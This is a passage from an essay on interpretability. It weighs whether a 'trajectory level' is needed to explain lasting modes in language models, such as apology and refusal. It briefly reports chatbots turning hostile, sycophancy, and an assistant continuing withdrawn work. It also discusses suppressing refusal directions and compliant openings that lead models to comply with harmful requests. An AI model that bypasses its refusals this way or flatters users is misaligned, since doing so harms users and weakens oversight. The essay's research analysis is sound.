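effect = (Δ after transplant − Δ recipient) / (Δ donor − Δ recipient)

so 0 means that nothing changed and 1 means that the donor's preference took over completely. The effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. The last figure is less impressive than it looks. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and this late in the network the transplanted vector determines nearly everything about the next token, whichever theory is right.

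A finer test covered connections that had never appeared in the recipient's own walk. By layer 26 the transplant promoted these too, which the experimenters took as evidence against mere copying. But the donor's walk was 1,400 tokens long, on a map with at most 24 connections, so it almost certainly included them. The transplant could therefore have carried over predictions that the donor run had copied. Steering gave cleaner evidence that the model represents the type of map. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations recovered 45% of the full effect, compared with 2% for a random vector of the same length. The difference vector was much less effective at promoting particular unseen connections.

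The experimenters concluded that copying and inference operate side by side. They did not disable individual heads, so how much copying and inference each contribute remains unknown. Their evidence for inference also came from changing the model's internal states. If Llama does infer the map, some mechanism in the network carries out the inference, so the experiment was comparing two mechanisms, and a defender of circuits could accept either result.

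### Thousands of tokens

The main objection to circuits is that they are local. The explanations of "Mary" and "rabbit" each concern one word, whereas Gemma's apologies went on for thousands of tokens. Common methods reinforce this narrow focus. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that standard searches for circuits decide once, for all token positions together, whether to include each connection. When the paper scored positions separately, it found that between 64% and 74% of the measured influence was at the position where the model makes its prediction.

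Some researchers deliberately leave out generated text. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) made models answer logic problems immediately, without writing down any steps. They did this because written steps go back into the context and serve as external memory, so any organisation they found might belong to the text and not to the network. This is sensible if the network is the object of study, but in a long reply, the text that goes back into the context is a large part of what needs explaining.

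Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition sharpens the objection. They write that "only systems behave", and even a two-word reply requires a system, because it takes a sampler as well as a model. They expect model-level explanations to fall short when the relation between model and system is complex, as when many models interact. It is debatable whether ordinary sampling is complex enough for that.

A mechanist can reply that the forward passes are linked. At each new token, the attention heads read from the key-value cache, which carries everything the earlier text contributes to the prediction. Attribution graphs can include these links. Those in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), for example, connect token positions as well as layers. In the rhyme experiment, Claude computed a state at the newline in one pass and used it to choose a word several passes later.

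The same reasoning might apply to Gemma. Some components could mark earlier sentences as apologetic. Heads at later tokens could attend to those sentences and make another apology more probable, and each new apology would give the heads more to attend to. Nobody has shown that Gemma works like this, but researchers could test it by blocking those heads from attending to the earlier apologies while leaving the text in place. The habit should then fade. If it did, persistence would be a feedback loop with identifiable parts, explained by mechanisms rather than competing with them as an explanation.

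The reply is strongest where the influence is direct. As *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) points out, an early token can affect a much later one either directly or through the tokens generated in between. When token 900 attends to token 200, the causal chain is unbroken inside the network. But if token 200 makes an apology at token 500 more likely, and that apology affects token 900, the chain includes a random draw. Circuits can explain the probabilities at each draw, but to explain the typical course of a conversation, a mechanist has to consider many texts that the model might have written. That explanation can still be causal and mechanistic, though it is no longer model-level. Since Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the requirement that explanations be model-level as an accident of history, a mechanist could give it up without losing much.

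This approach has partly explained one lasting mode, refusal. Researchers have found that refusal in chat models depends on a few directions in activation space, and that classifying a request as harmful is separable from refusing it. These findings support the case for circuits because they trace a broad pattern of behaviour to something small and specific inside the network. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, distinguish between finding out what a network represents and finding out what operations it performs on those representations. A refusal direction is a finding of the first kind. It doesn't explain how the model computes its position along that direction or what keeps it there from one token to the next.

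Tracing an entire conversation is harder because of the number of features involved. With 128 active features per token at each of four layers, a conversation of 250 tokens gives 128,000 nodes. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, reduced this by averaging the model's activations over each turn and extracting features from the averages. If the conversation has ten turns, about 5,000 nodes remain. Their estimate of how strongly feature A in one turn influences feature B in a later turn is

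W(A→B) = (1/|T|) · Σ α(t) · (d · g(t)), with the sum over all tokens t in A's turn

where |T| is the number of tokens in that turn, α(t) is the strength of A at token t, d is the direction in the residual stream that corresponds to A, and g(t) measures how much B responds to a small change in the residual stream at t. The weight is therefore A's strength multiplied by B's sensitivity to A, averaged over the turn.

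Der and colleagues applied this to a 14-turn chatbot conversation from an existing dataset that ended in repetitive, degenerate text. They ran the transcript through Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not written it, and built the graph from that model's activations. Automatic pruning cut the graph from 10.4 million connections to about 110,000, and the researchers then selected the important ones by hand. They traced the repetition back to a feature for attempts to override a model's safety rules, and from there to the subjects of earlier turns. A graph built from ordinary token features led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which did not explain the repetition.

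To check the estimated influences, Der and colleagues ran 36,000 interventions on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. Influences nearly always had the predicted sign. Their predicted sizes were less accurate in longer conversations, probably because the formula assumes small, separate effects, and real effects interact. The check therefore gives weaker support for long conversations, which matter most to the case for circuits. The conversation they traced was more than twice as long as any they tested.

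The features that made the graph readable are also rather different from the heads that copied "Mary". Der and colleagues gave a language model a summary of a turn, and in 79.7% of direct comparisons it judged that turn-averaged features described the turn more completely than ordinary ones. Ordinary features were better for picking out the exact text from ten candidates, with 95.0% accuracy against 73.9%. Averaging discards the details of individual tokens and keeps properties such as an enthusiastic tone or a habit of confidently stating falsehoods. Researchers can still intervene on these features, so a mechanist can reasonably claim them as parts. But a property that belongs to a whole turn and isn't visible in single tokens is very close to what Kelly means by a mode.

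## The case for a separate trajectory level

A mode is a recognisable pattern of behaviour that lasts over many tokens, such as apologising or writing formally. Features averaged over a turn may show which mode a model is in, but Kelly wants to know how the model entered that mode and what would move it out. He argues that researchers cannot even pose these questions properly with their current concepts and need a new level of explanation to do so.

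### The argument

In outline, Kelly's argument has five premises:

1. Generation may have stable modes that a model leaves only when a push exceeds some threshold, and leaving a mode may take a harder push than entering it.
2. To find out, researchers must be able to describe the cost of moving between modes.
3. Explanations by conditioning, by circuits and by beliefs all treat inference as a kind of process that cannot have such costs.
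4. If we treat generation as a path through a space of possible states, we can define these costs and measure them.
5. A description belongs to a level of its own if it raises questions that neighbouring levels cannot express, and if answering them explains something those levels leave unexplained.

The description of generation as a path belongs to its own level of explanation and does more than restate known facts.

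A marble on an uneven surface illustrates this. If the marble is near the edge of a deep dip, a light tap can send it in. Once it is at the bottom, it rolls back after any tap too weak to carry it over the rim. The resting point is an attractor, and its basin is all the places from which the marble would roll there. Kelly suspects that apology and refusal have basins like this.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that existing explanations can't account for regions that are harder to leave than to enter. In the conditioning account, each step applies the same function to a slightly longer text. We can ask how probable an apology is after a given text, but Kelly objects that the account contains no such regions. He similarly objects that circuits don't have modes because "they have inputs and outputs". The remaining account, which he calls quasi-cognitive, describes models in terms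 of beliefs and intentions. It lets us say that Gemma has taken an apologetic stance, but this is ordinary talk about people and doesn't explain why a stance lasts or how much pressure would change it.

Kelly expects critics to reply that a modest extension of an existing account would be enough. He answers that no extension could work, because none of these accounts treats inference as the right kind of process. That largely repeats the premise. A description can leave something out without ruling it out. A complete table of where the marble goes next from every position and after every tap would not list the dips, but anyone could work out from it where they are and how deep they go. The next-token probabilities for every possible context might contain the information about modes in the same way.

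His own test adds to the difficulty. He proposes to compare the push needed to leave a mode with the push needed to enter it, and predicts that the two will be about equal if conditioning is the full explanation. We can derive that prediction only if we can say what conditioning implies about entering and leaving modes. He could reply that we make the comparison from the trajectory level, by considering what would happen if there were nothing but conditioning. That reply would save the argument only in a weaker form. It would show, correctly, that researchers need definitions of a mode, a push and a threshold, but not that conditioning is the wrong kind of process.

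### How much Kelly claims

The first premise is only that generation may have these properties. Kelly reports no measurements of his own. He cites mathematical results about attention and experiments on persistence and recovery, but accepts that none of them distinguishes his hypothesis from its rivals. He would prefer the simpler accounts if the measurements he proposes also failed to do so.

This caution is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. Kelly insists that the gap is conceptual, so more data gathered within the existing frameworks could not fill it. Yet he also writes that if entry and exit turn out to be equally hard in every mode, "the trajectory level is not required". The question would still have been sensible in that case, but its answer would be fairly uninteresting. Whether the level is worth having therefore depends on the experiment, and elsewhere he calls it only a candidate.

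The preprint has one author, and its archive record lists it as submitted to the journal *AI & Society*. It does not seem to have received a published reply.

### Four strata in one system

Kelly places trajectories second among four strata, after the geometry of the model's representations. Training must compress the regularities of an enormous body of text into a limited number of weights. In a companion preprint, *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing*, Kelly argues that this kind of compression keeps recurring patterns but loses the link between a statement and its evidence. A model can write "as the survey found" with no connection to any survey. The trajectory preprint assumes this view of compression without defending it.

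Kelly compares the geometry to a map. The second stratum, trajectory dynamics, concerns how generation moves across the map, which regions it stays in, and whether its route affects where it goes next. The third is alignment, the training that makes a model helpful and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Kelly treats what this training produces as control signals that redirect the path. The fourth is observable output, including persistent behaviour. Kelly says this stratum is not a mechanism, so the scheme consists of three kinds of explanation and a list of things to explain.

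In Gemma's case, the geometry would include whatever the model has learned about how apology, frustration and despair relate to one another. The dynamics would cover the slide from polite regret into rows of crying emoji, and the emoji would be output. The retraining by Soligo and colleagues, which made frustrated replies rare, is harder to place. It may have added a signal that steers Gemma away from frustration, or changed the geometry so that frustration no longer lies nearby, and either change would involve adjusting the same weights.

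Kelly concedes that the separation between a language model's strata is "an analytical achievement, not a structural given". Alignment training, for example, changes the map as well as adding control over it. An engineer designing a cash register can choose the procedure and the gears separately, but nobody made separate decisions about a language model's strata. This does not necessarily defeat the case for a trajectory level, since Marr's levels also apply to brains, which nobody designed. But researchers cannot point to a part of the network and call it the trajectory level, so they have to justify the level by the questions it helps them answer.

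### Refusal as a change of course

The findings on refusal best illustrate what Kelly means by control. Researchers can make a chat model refuse harmless requests by adding a certain direction to its activations, and make it comply with harmful ones by suppressing that direction. A mechanist would say that training has produced mechanisms that detect harmful requests and generate refusals. Kelly accepts this account of the mechanism but thinks it is incomplete. The added direction does not determine the wording of the refusal, so the model might apologise, cite a policy or suggest something safer. He therefore describes the direction as a compact signal that changes where generation is heading without fixing where it ends.

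The contrast between circuits and control signals is less sharp than he suggests. He identifies a circuit by the function it computes and a control signal by its effect on the path, but one thing can meet both descriptions. If a circuit computed the signal, a mechanist could explain how the network produces it, while someone studying trajectories could ask how the signal affects the rest of the reply.

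Kelly also cites a 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that alignment training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. On his reading, the training mainly sets the initial direction, and the landscape and the model's own text then guide the rest, so a reply that opens with "Sure, here is" tends to go on complying. He rightly offers this as an interpretation rather than as evidence, since conditioning explains the pattern just as well. If training makes a compliant opening very improbable but hardly changes the probabilities of what follows one, most replies will be refusals, but a reply that does start by complying will continue to comply.

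The trajectory view contributes more on robustness. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards replies that people rate highly. Developers usually think of it as changing the probabilities of different replies. Kelly suggests that it may also change the landscape, or may merely add a signal that steers around a dangerous region. Two models could then refuse equally often and still differ in safety. In one, training has flattened the basin for harmful behaviour, so a user who tricks the model into a harmful sentence gains little, because the model soon recovers. In the other, the basin is as deep as ever, and the same trick has lasting effects. Kelly infers that a strong signal over a deep basin could be less reliable than a weak signal over a flat landscape.

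If Kelly is right, counting refusals is a poor way to measure robustness. Evaluators would also have to start a model off in harmful behaviour and see whether it recovers. That test would be useful whichever account is correct. Kelly also makes the more specific prediction that if a mode is hard to leave because of the landscape, it should remain so when researchers suppress the refusal direction.

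The retrained Gemma looks a little like the model with the deep basin. It hardly ever became frustrated on its own, but when made to continue frustrated text, it stayed frustrated about as often as the base model. This fits Kelly's view that the landscape comes mainly from pretraining, the initial training on text, and that alignment works within it. But conditioning explains the result equally well. To distinguish the two explanations, a test would have to compare how hard it is to push each model out of frustration, as well as how often each stays frustrated.

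### From Marr's algorithmic level to a new one

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly had already argued that something was missing, but he looked for it within Marr's scheme. In his view, researchers who start from the training objective never explain the model's internal organisation, and those who start from circuits never explain the whole system. He compared a full catalogue of circuits to a list of engine parts, which doesn't explain how the engine works. Those who start from behaviour and describe it in terms of thought, he thought, don't explain the mechanism.

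He called for a "middle-level theory" to connect the three, and took the French engineer Sadi Carnot as his precedent. Before statistical mechanics existed, Carnot had worked out what a theory of heat engines would have to explain. Kelly wrote that a theory of language models should explain four things: why learning to predict text produces such rich representations, how local mechanisms combine into overall behaviour, how representations affect output, and why some abilities appear suddenly during training. He did not include lasting modes or how hard they are to leave. The closest he came was to describe output as the product of "structured traversal" through a space of representations.

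The later preprint gives this traversal its own level. Kelly argues that the compression account describes what kind of thing a model is but not how it behaves over time. However, *Beyond Pattern Matching* follows Marr in assigning both representations and the procedures that operate on them to the algorithmic level. Procedures take place over time, and the order of their steps is part of the algorithm, as when a till carries a digit from one column to the next. Kelly therefore needs to explain why a procedure's dynamics should fall outside its description. His only argument is that existing accounts cannot express the cost of moving between modes.

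The change may be smaller than it appears. Kelly meant the middle level to link the training objective, the internal organisation and the behaviour, which makes it broader than Marr's algorithmic level. A theory of trajectories could be one part of that level. The two preprints would then disagree more about how to count levels than about what language models do.

### Earlier dynamical pictures

Kelly wants to unify existing ideas and draw testable consequences from them, and he does not claim to be the first to describe these models in dynamical terms. Some earlier work concerns the path through a model's layers. *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (2024) found that an equation with a random term and only a few parameters describes these paths well. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), which he cites, reported attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers. The closest earlier work on generated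 text appeared in posts on AI safety forums, which he does not cite.

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed simulator theory, which compares a language model to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to objects that obey those laws. The same fixed weights can produce a polite assistant and a scheming villain, so we learn little about what a model can do in general from one character.

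Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) described unusually uniform replies from an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, and originally attributed them to RLHF. After learning that the model had probably not been trained with RLHF, its author changed the title and added a correction, but kept the observations. This gives Kelly some support, because a description of stable behaviour remained useful after the explanation of its origin turned out to be wrong.

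Jan K and other members of a seminar on simulator theory went further in January 2023, with a proposal they called semiotic physics. In their simplest example, they simulated coin tosses by allowing OpenAI's ada model to produce only the tokens 0 and 1, and looked at the probabilities of different sequences. The probability of any particular sequence halves with each toss of a fair coin, but the probability of ada producing an unbroken run of zeros fell much more slowly, because after four or five identical tokens the model assigned a high probability to the same one again. Jan K gave such runs as an example of an absorbing sequence, one that the model cannot easily escape.

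They also defined attractor and chaotic sequences by what happens to two texts that begin almost alike. If d(0) is the initial difference in meaning and d(t) the difference after t more tokens, then roughly

d(t) = d(0) · e^(λt)

where λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is 0.1, the difference doubles about every seven tokens, and the sequence is chaotic. If λ is −0.1, the difference halves about every seven tokens, so different beginnings lead to much the same place. This is an attractor sequence.

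These definitions count against Kelly's claim that conditioning excludes such questions. The only rule of motion in semiotic physics is the probability of the next token given the text so far. The seminar added a measure of similarity in meaning and could then ask which patterns were stable. The seminar acknowledged in a footnote that talk of an "attractor landscape" solves nothing by itself, and that without mathematics and algorithms "introducing vocabulary just begs the question". Kelly, by contrast, sees a reason to recognise a new level when a vocabulary opens up new questions.

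Readers found mistakes in both of the post's mathematical propositions, which Jan K corrected in February. They also disagreed about what the state of the system was. Jan K had chosen the latest token, partly to simplify the mathematics. One commenter replied that this might work for a series of coin tosses but not for a model writing out the digits of pi, where the next digit depends on how many have gone before. Using the whole text as the state would provide enough information, but the whole text never recurs. Kelly's proposed measure of how far a model occupies a mode avoids both extremes, although it leaves out much of what determines the next token.

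*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, from March 2023, is the earlier post closest to Kelly's hypothesis. It uses Bayesian reasoning to argue that some characters are easier to enter than to leave. Suppose a chatbot has been polite so far. Its text could come from a sincerely polite character or a rude one who is pretending. A polite sentence fits both, so it barely helps distinguish them, but a rude sentence almost rules out the sincere character.

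Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of sincerity, and that the sincere character writes a rude sentence 0.1% of the time and the pretender 5% of the time. One rude sentence multiplies the odds by 0.001/0.05, or 0.02, which raises the probability of the pretender from 10% to about 85%. Each polite sentence multiplies the odds by only 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05, so undoing the effect of the rude one would take 78 polite sentences.

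The Waluigi Effect mega-post concluded that a chatbot would collapse into the rude character if the conversation went on long enough. A commenter objected that this does not follow for an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and imagined two programs, one that writes random ones and zeros and one that writes only zeros. A single 1 rules out the second program, but no number of zeros can completely rule out the first. Yet if the reasoner starts with even odds and samples one digit at a time, updating after each, half of its sequences will consist entirely of zeros, because sampling this way is equivalent to choosing a program at the start and letting it write everything. By the same reasoning, the polite chatbot would turn out to be a pretender in 10% of conversations, however long they lasted. A rude sentence can therefore be very hard to undo even if there is no general pull towards rudeness.

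Falck and colleagues showed that real models depart from this ideal, so the models might still drift towards particular characters. The post's evidence of such drift was a set of published conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and never became friendly again. But people are more likely to publish such conversations than dull ones in which the chatbot recovers. Kelly's plan to apply matched pushes in both directions would be a much better test.

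## The case that existing levels already cover trajectories

Someone can accept that language models need explaining at several levels and still think the existing levels are enough. On this view, modes and the moves between them are either part of the algorithm the model runs or what we see when we follow its behaviour for longer. A researcher could therefore apply Kelly's matched pushes, find that apology is harder to leave than to enter, and still deny that the result calls for a new level of explanation.

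### Staying and leaving in Marr's scheme

Kelly says that levels of the kind Marr described leave questions about persistence and thresholds "unformulable", but he argues this in detail only for conditioning, circuits and talk of beliefs. Marr's levels are broader than any of these. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply them to both brains and artificial networks. They define the computational level by asking what a system should output given its inputs, its current state and the time, so the scheme already includes state and time.

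One of their examples even contains a threshold. An animal feeding in one place has to decide when to move on. It does best to leave when it finds food more slowly than the average for the area, and many species do this. Suppose a bird finds ten seeds a minute in one bush and the average is six. If we remove three seeds a minute, the bird stays, but if we remove five, it leaves. We can predict from the problem the bird has to solve that a weak disturbance will have no effect and a stronger one will end the behaviour.

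Ku and colleagues mention the similar question of how many more tokens a language model should generate before it answers. They recommend resource-rational analysis, which looks for the procedure that makes the best use of limited time and effort. Under this approach, a model should stop reasoning once the likely benefit of further tokens no longer justifies the time and effort of generating them.

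However, an ideal forager never stays too long, and Gemma wastes tokens on rows of crying emoji. To explain why a model continues a habit after it stops being useful, we have to ask what procedure the model follows, which is a question for the algorithmic level. The two papers disagree about which methods to use to answer it.

| Method | Ku and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing behaviour with an ideal Bayesian learner | Computational | Computational |
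| Inferring how a system works from its errors and judgements | Algorithmic | Mostly computational |
| Studying the geometry of activations | Implementational | Algorithmic |
| Sparse autoencoders, which separate overlapping features | Implementational | Algorithmic |
| Finding circuits and disabling them | Implementational | Implementational |

Ku et al. count activations as the physical form a representation takes. He et al. reserve the implementational level for work that ties a function to particular components. They place the geometry of representations above that level because two networks with different architectures can arrange the same information in the same way.

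Both schemes have a level for every part of a study of how Gemma's frustration grows over a conversation, though seldom the same level. Scoring Gemma's replies turn by turn would be computational work for He and colleagues and probably algorithmic work for Ku and colleagues. Reading frustration from the activations would be algorithmic for He and colleagues and implementational for Ku and colleagues. Both groups would classify disabling the attention heads that attend to earlier apologies as implementational.

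He and colleagues also describe methods for following a process through time. Neuroscientists can reduce the activity of many neurons to a few dimensions and trace its path. In the prefrontal cortex, such paths often begin with a steady build-up and then rotate in a more complicated way. Neuroscientists can also train a probe on activity at one moment and test it at others to see how stable the brain's code is. A researcher could likewise train a probe for frustration on Gemma's second turn and test it on the eighth. If the probe still worked, the same internal state would probably underlie the early and late apologies. If it failed, something else might be producing the later ones. He and colleagues place both methods at the algorithmic level and add no separate level for time.

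Fitting the methods into the existing levels doesn't settle what kind of explanation their results provide. Ku and colleagues accept that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and that Marr's scheme is not the only possible one. Allen Newell and John Anderson each suggested dividing the algorithmic level into the algorithms and the cognitive architecture that runs them. Kelly could ask for a similar division between a procedure and its long-run dynamics. His critics could readily accept this, because dividing a level is a smaller change than adding one.

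*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends treating the choice of level as a hypothesis and testing it with evidence from neighbouring levels. Someone who finds a lasting mode should check whether a few heads or features are enough to produce it. If they find such heads first, they should check that these account for the mode for as long as it lasts, not just in its first sentence.

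### Length of time as a separate axis

A finer scheme makes it easier to see what is new about trajectories. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, classifies explanations along four axes. The level of organisation is roughly the size of the parts, from single neurons to whole models. The mode of analysis is the kind of account given, such as a mechanism or a statistical law. Temporal scope is the period the explanation covers, and scope of generalisation is how widely it is supposed to hold.

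The paper applies the axes to in-context learning and to grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly starts getting new ones right. A snapshot of the finished network would not reveal that history. *Position* (2026), which argues that a science of AI must study training, describes a case where researchers were misled by relying on a snapshot. They had interpreted networks by looking for neurons that respond selectively, but later work found that this selectivity was left over from early training. Both explanations concern individual neurons, but the later one also covers how their selectivity arose. Temporal scope can therefore vary while the level of organisation stays fixed.

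The table below places the dispute over text generation on the same axes. This placement extends the taxonomy and does not come from the paper.

| Account | Level of organisation | Mode of analysis | Temporal scope | Scope of generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | The model and its text | Probabilistic | One token, repeated | Any text for the chain rule; one model and persona for a fitted formula |
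| Circuits | Heads and features | Mechanistic | Usually one forward pass | Usually one task in one model |
| Trajectories | The model and its text | Dynamical | Hundreds or thousands of tokens | Many kinds of mode, if Kelly is right |

Conditioning and trajectories have the same entry for level of organisation. Both concern a model together with the text it is adding to, and they differ most clearly in how much of that text they cover at once. Other accounts can also cover long stretches. Der and colleagues traced features across a 14-turn conversation, which gave a circuit-style explanation a long temporal scope. A trajectory can also be very short, such as a path through the layers of one forward pass. If any account can be stretched or shortened in this way, then "trajectory" describes a choice of time scale that is open to all of them.

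Kelly could reply that the accounts also differ in their mode of analysis. They do, but an account can be both probabilistic and dynamical, as semiotic physics was. A dynamical analysis may be the most useful way to study long replies and still be compatible with conditioning.

### Beliefs, understanding and personas

Kelly objects that explanations in terms of beliefs describe a stance but cannot show why it lasts or what would change it. In everyday use, they often show both. If a colleague keeps apologising because she thinks you are still angry, her belief explains the apologies, and telling her you aren't should end them. Gemma's user was still rejecting its answers at the eighth turn, so its behaviour could at least be explained in the same way, by a belief that the user was still dissatisfied.

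Researchers can also quantify such explanations. In the belief-dynamics formula of Bigelow and colleagues, the crossover point is the number of examples needed to give a model an even chance of adopting a persona. This measures, in terms of belief, how hard it is to enter a persona, although nobody has used the formula to measure how hard it is to leave one. Kelly cites two 2025 studies of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, that track how a model's stance changes under pressure, including the turn at which it first gives way and the number of times it changes its position. He says these can be read as measures of transition cost, which seems to conflict with his claim that an account in terms of stances cannot represent such costs.

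He is right that a measurement is not yet an explanation. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz go further and tie talk of understanding to structures inside the network. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, each of which consists in making connections.

Conceptual understanding comes first, and a model has it when a single feature responds to many different manifestations of the same thing. One example is a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responds to descriptions in several languages and to pictures. It responds most strongly only when the bridge is present. It also affects behaviour, since the model brought up the bridge whatever the subject when Anthropic amplified the feature, and even named it as the most calorific food at McDonald's. Some features, such as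 one for refusing to answer, concern the model's own task rather than the outside world.

At the second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, a model connects features to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. At the third, principled understanding, it replaces a collection of memorised facts with a circuit that captures the rule behind them. Beckmann and Queloz think grokking may be an example of this change, because a network's internal complexity often falls just as it begins to generalise.

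The tiers suggest different explanations of a lasting stance. The bridge feature explains the model's fixation on the bridge, but it doesn't show that a stance can sustain itself, because Anthropic kept the feature amplified throughout. State-of-the-world understanding is more promising. It could explain why the coding assistant went on defining audit_log after the user had withdrawn the request. The model may never have updated its representation of which requests were in force, in which case correcting that representation should end the habit. If the representation was already correct, this explanation would fail and we would need another, perhaps attention heads that copy earlier code. Researchers could test this by using a probe for "this request still applies" and then intervening on whatever it detects.

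A model could also do both at once. Beckmann and Queloz argue that machine understanding is radically unlike ours because of "parallel mechanisms", in which several processes contribute to the same task. One part of the network might represent the request as withdrawn while another continues the pattern in the text. This would fit the case in which the assistant defined the function right beside a comment that it had been removed. The question of what the assistant "really believes" would then have no simple answer, though each mechanism could still be explained.

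Persona accounts explain a model's stance by the character it is playing. In the Bayesian version, each line in that character's voice makes another more probable. This explains why a persona lasts and why text the character would be unlikely to write would change it. But a model may not have a consistent character to begin with. Kelly cites a 2025 study by Tosato and colleagues in which personality measurements shifted with small changes to the prompt and with the conversation history, and larger models were only slightly more stable. He suggests that personality traits may occupy shallow basins and refusal a deep one. That is possible, but without a separate measure of depth, any degree of stability would fit his suggestion.

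His charge is therefore too strong as a general claim. A model's beliefs or persona can explain why a stance lasts when something the model represents gives it a reason to continue. They explain much less when that reason is gone and the model has registered the change. Even then, the stance might last because of a copying mechanism rather than a basin.

### When a time scale has its own laws

Kelly could accept that trajectories differ from conditioning mainly in temporal scope and argue that some time scales deserve to be called levels. He draws an analogy with the physicist Hermann Haken's principle that when a system is close to a critical point, where its behaviour is about to change in kind, a few slow variables can govern many fast ones. For Kelly, the slow variables would be the degrees to which a model occupies its various modes, and the fast ones would be the probabilities of individual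 tokens. If the slow variables followed stable laws of their own, we could predict how long an apology would last from a few numbers without consulting the whole text, and describing the difference as one of "temporal scope" would understate it.

He and colleagues provide some support with the example of flocking birds. We could never discover a rule such as "steer to the average heading of your neighbours" by studying one bird on its own. Likewise, we might never notice a law of apology by studying one token at a time. But each bird still follows the rule by responding to the birds around it, much as a model computes each token from the text before it. The example shows that we may have to watch a long stretch of text to discover a regularity, but not that the regularity is independent of the process that produces each step.

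Kelly's analogy with Haken also needs more support. He offers no evidence that language models are near a critical point when they generate text, and the analogy fits awkwardly with his view that the strongest evidence for basins is path dependence. He means that two replies with the same occupancy could differ in how hard the mode is to leave, depending on how each reply got there. If so, occupancy alone cannot predict what happens next, and the law needs at least one more variable. Kelly could add one, such as the number of tokens since the model entered the mode, and a law with two or three slow variables would still be a considerable simplification. But each variable he adds to capture the history brings the description closer to the full context, which conditioning already uses.

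## What makes a level of explanation distinct

A law with two or three slow variables would help predict how long a chatbot will keep apologising. Whether it would amount to a separate level of explanation depends on the criteria for a level, and philosophers and complexity scientists have proposed quite different ones. A trajectory level could meet some of these criteria and fail others.

### Questions that other levels cannot express

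Kelly extends Marr with his own test, which counts a level as genuine if its concepts and questions are "not naturally expressible within adjacent levels" and cannot be recovered from those levels without losing explanatory power. Elsewhere in the same preprint he makes a stronger claim, that existing accounts cannot address the cost of moving between modes at all. The test doesn't require this, since a level could pass even if adjacent levels could express its concepts awkwardly and with less explanatory power.

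We could work out the dips in a surface from a complete table of a marble's moves, even if the table doesn't list them, but we couldn't work out the winning margin of a race from a list of finishing positions. The list doesn't contain enough information for any definition to extract the margin.

Much of what Kelly wants to say about modes could be said in terms of conditioning, but hasn't been. Let M be the set of texts that a reader would classify as apologetic. The chain rule gives the probability that a text in M will still be in M after 100 more tokens. We can also ask how many calm sentences someone must insert before the text is more likely than not to leave M, and how many apologetic sentences it takes to bring a text into M. These definitions use only texts and probabilities.

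One of his quantities, resistance, can't be defined in a theory stated only in terms of texts. He measures it by the length of the shortest steering vector that pushes the model across a chosen threshold, and such a theory has no term for activations. Researchers who study circuits do have one, and they already use probes and steering vectors, so they would only need to add a rule for classifying states into modes. We can therefore express the question by combining two existing vocabularies, although someone who used only one of them might never have thought of it.

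That does not refute the weaker claim, but what counts as "natural" depends on training and habit, and the test is easy to pass. "How many crying emoji does Gemma produce per apology?" is not a natural question about attention heads, but that does not justify a separate level of explanation for emoji. Kelly guards against this by requiring the answers to explain something that neighbouring levels do not. A trajectory level would then need results as well as questions, and we would need another test for when a result explains something new.

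### Weak emergence

For this, Kelly draws on the philosopher Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997), which considers systems made of small parts that change according to fixed rules. A large-scale state of such a system is weakly emergent if we can derive it from the rules and the external conditions, but only by simulating the system one step at a time.

His main example is the Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Some patterns are easy to predict, such as a two-by-two block of live cells, which never changes. But a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino scatters debris in all directions, and the only known way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. It stops growing after 1,103 steps. Under different rules, where a dead cell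 comes alive whenever it has a live neighbour and no cell ever dies, we can work out the grid's state after a million steps without running any of them, so nothing about its growth is weakly emergent.

Bedau allows for chance by counting each random event as an external condition. In a language model, these events include the draws that select each token. Given the weights, the prompt and the draws, we can find out whether Gemma is still apologising at token 900 by running it for 900 tokens. The apology is weakly emergent only if no shorter derivation exists, even for an imaginary calculator of enormous speed. Kelly requires only that the pattern is not derivable in practice. Bedau later allowed for this in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, which accepts that emergence comes in degrees and describes a slightly weaker kind, for properties that we could derive without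 simulation in principle but have to simulate in practice.

Critics have questioned the criterion. In *Emergence and Simulation*, Baker asks whether we can clearly distinguish simulation from other ways of deriving a result. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that a criterion based on derivability concerns our knowledge rather than the system. The practical version is more vulnerable to this objection, because a level could then stop counting as distinct when a better mathematician found a shortcut.

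Being hard to derive is also a poor reason, on its own, to recognise a level. Bedau compares two streams of gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life. One stream comes from a disorderly heap of cells that happens to emit six gliders in a row. The other comes from a glider gun, a configuration that emits them at regular intervals. If something had destroyed the gun's first six gliders, it would have produced six more, and many differently built guns would have done the same. We can't say this of the heap. Bedau concludes that only robust regularities like the gun's reveal a real structure at the larger scale.

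Gemma's apologies would therefore have to persist in much the same way regardless of their exact wording or what triggered them. Soligo and colleagues provide a little support for this, since models often kept expressing frustration even after the experimenters paraphrased the earlier text. A single bizarre conversation would be more like the heap, even if it was hard to predict.

### Slow variables

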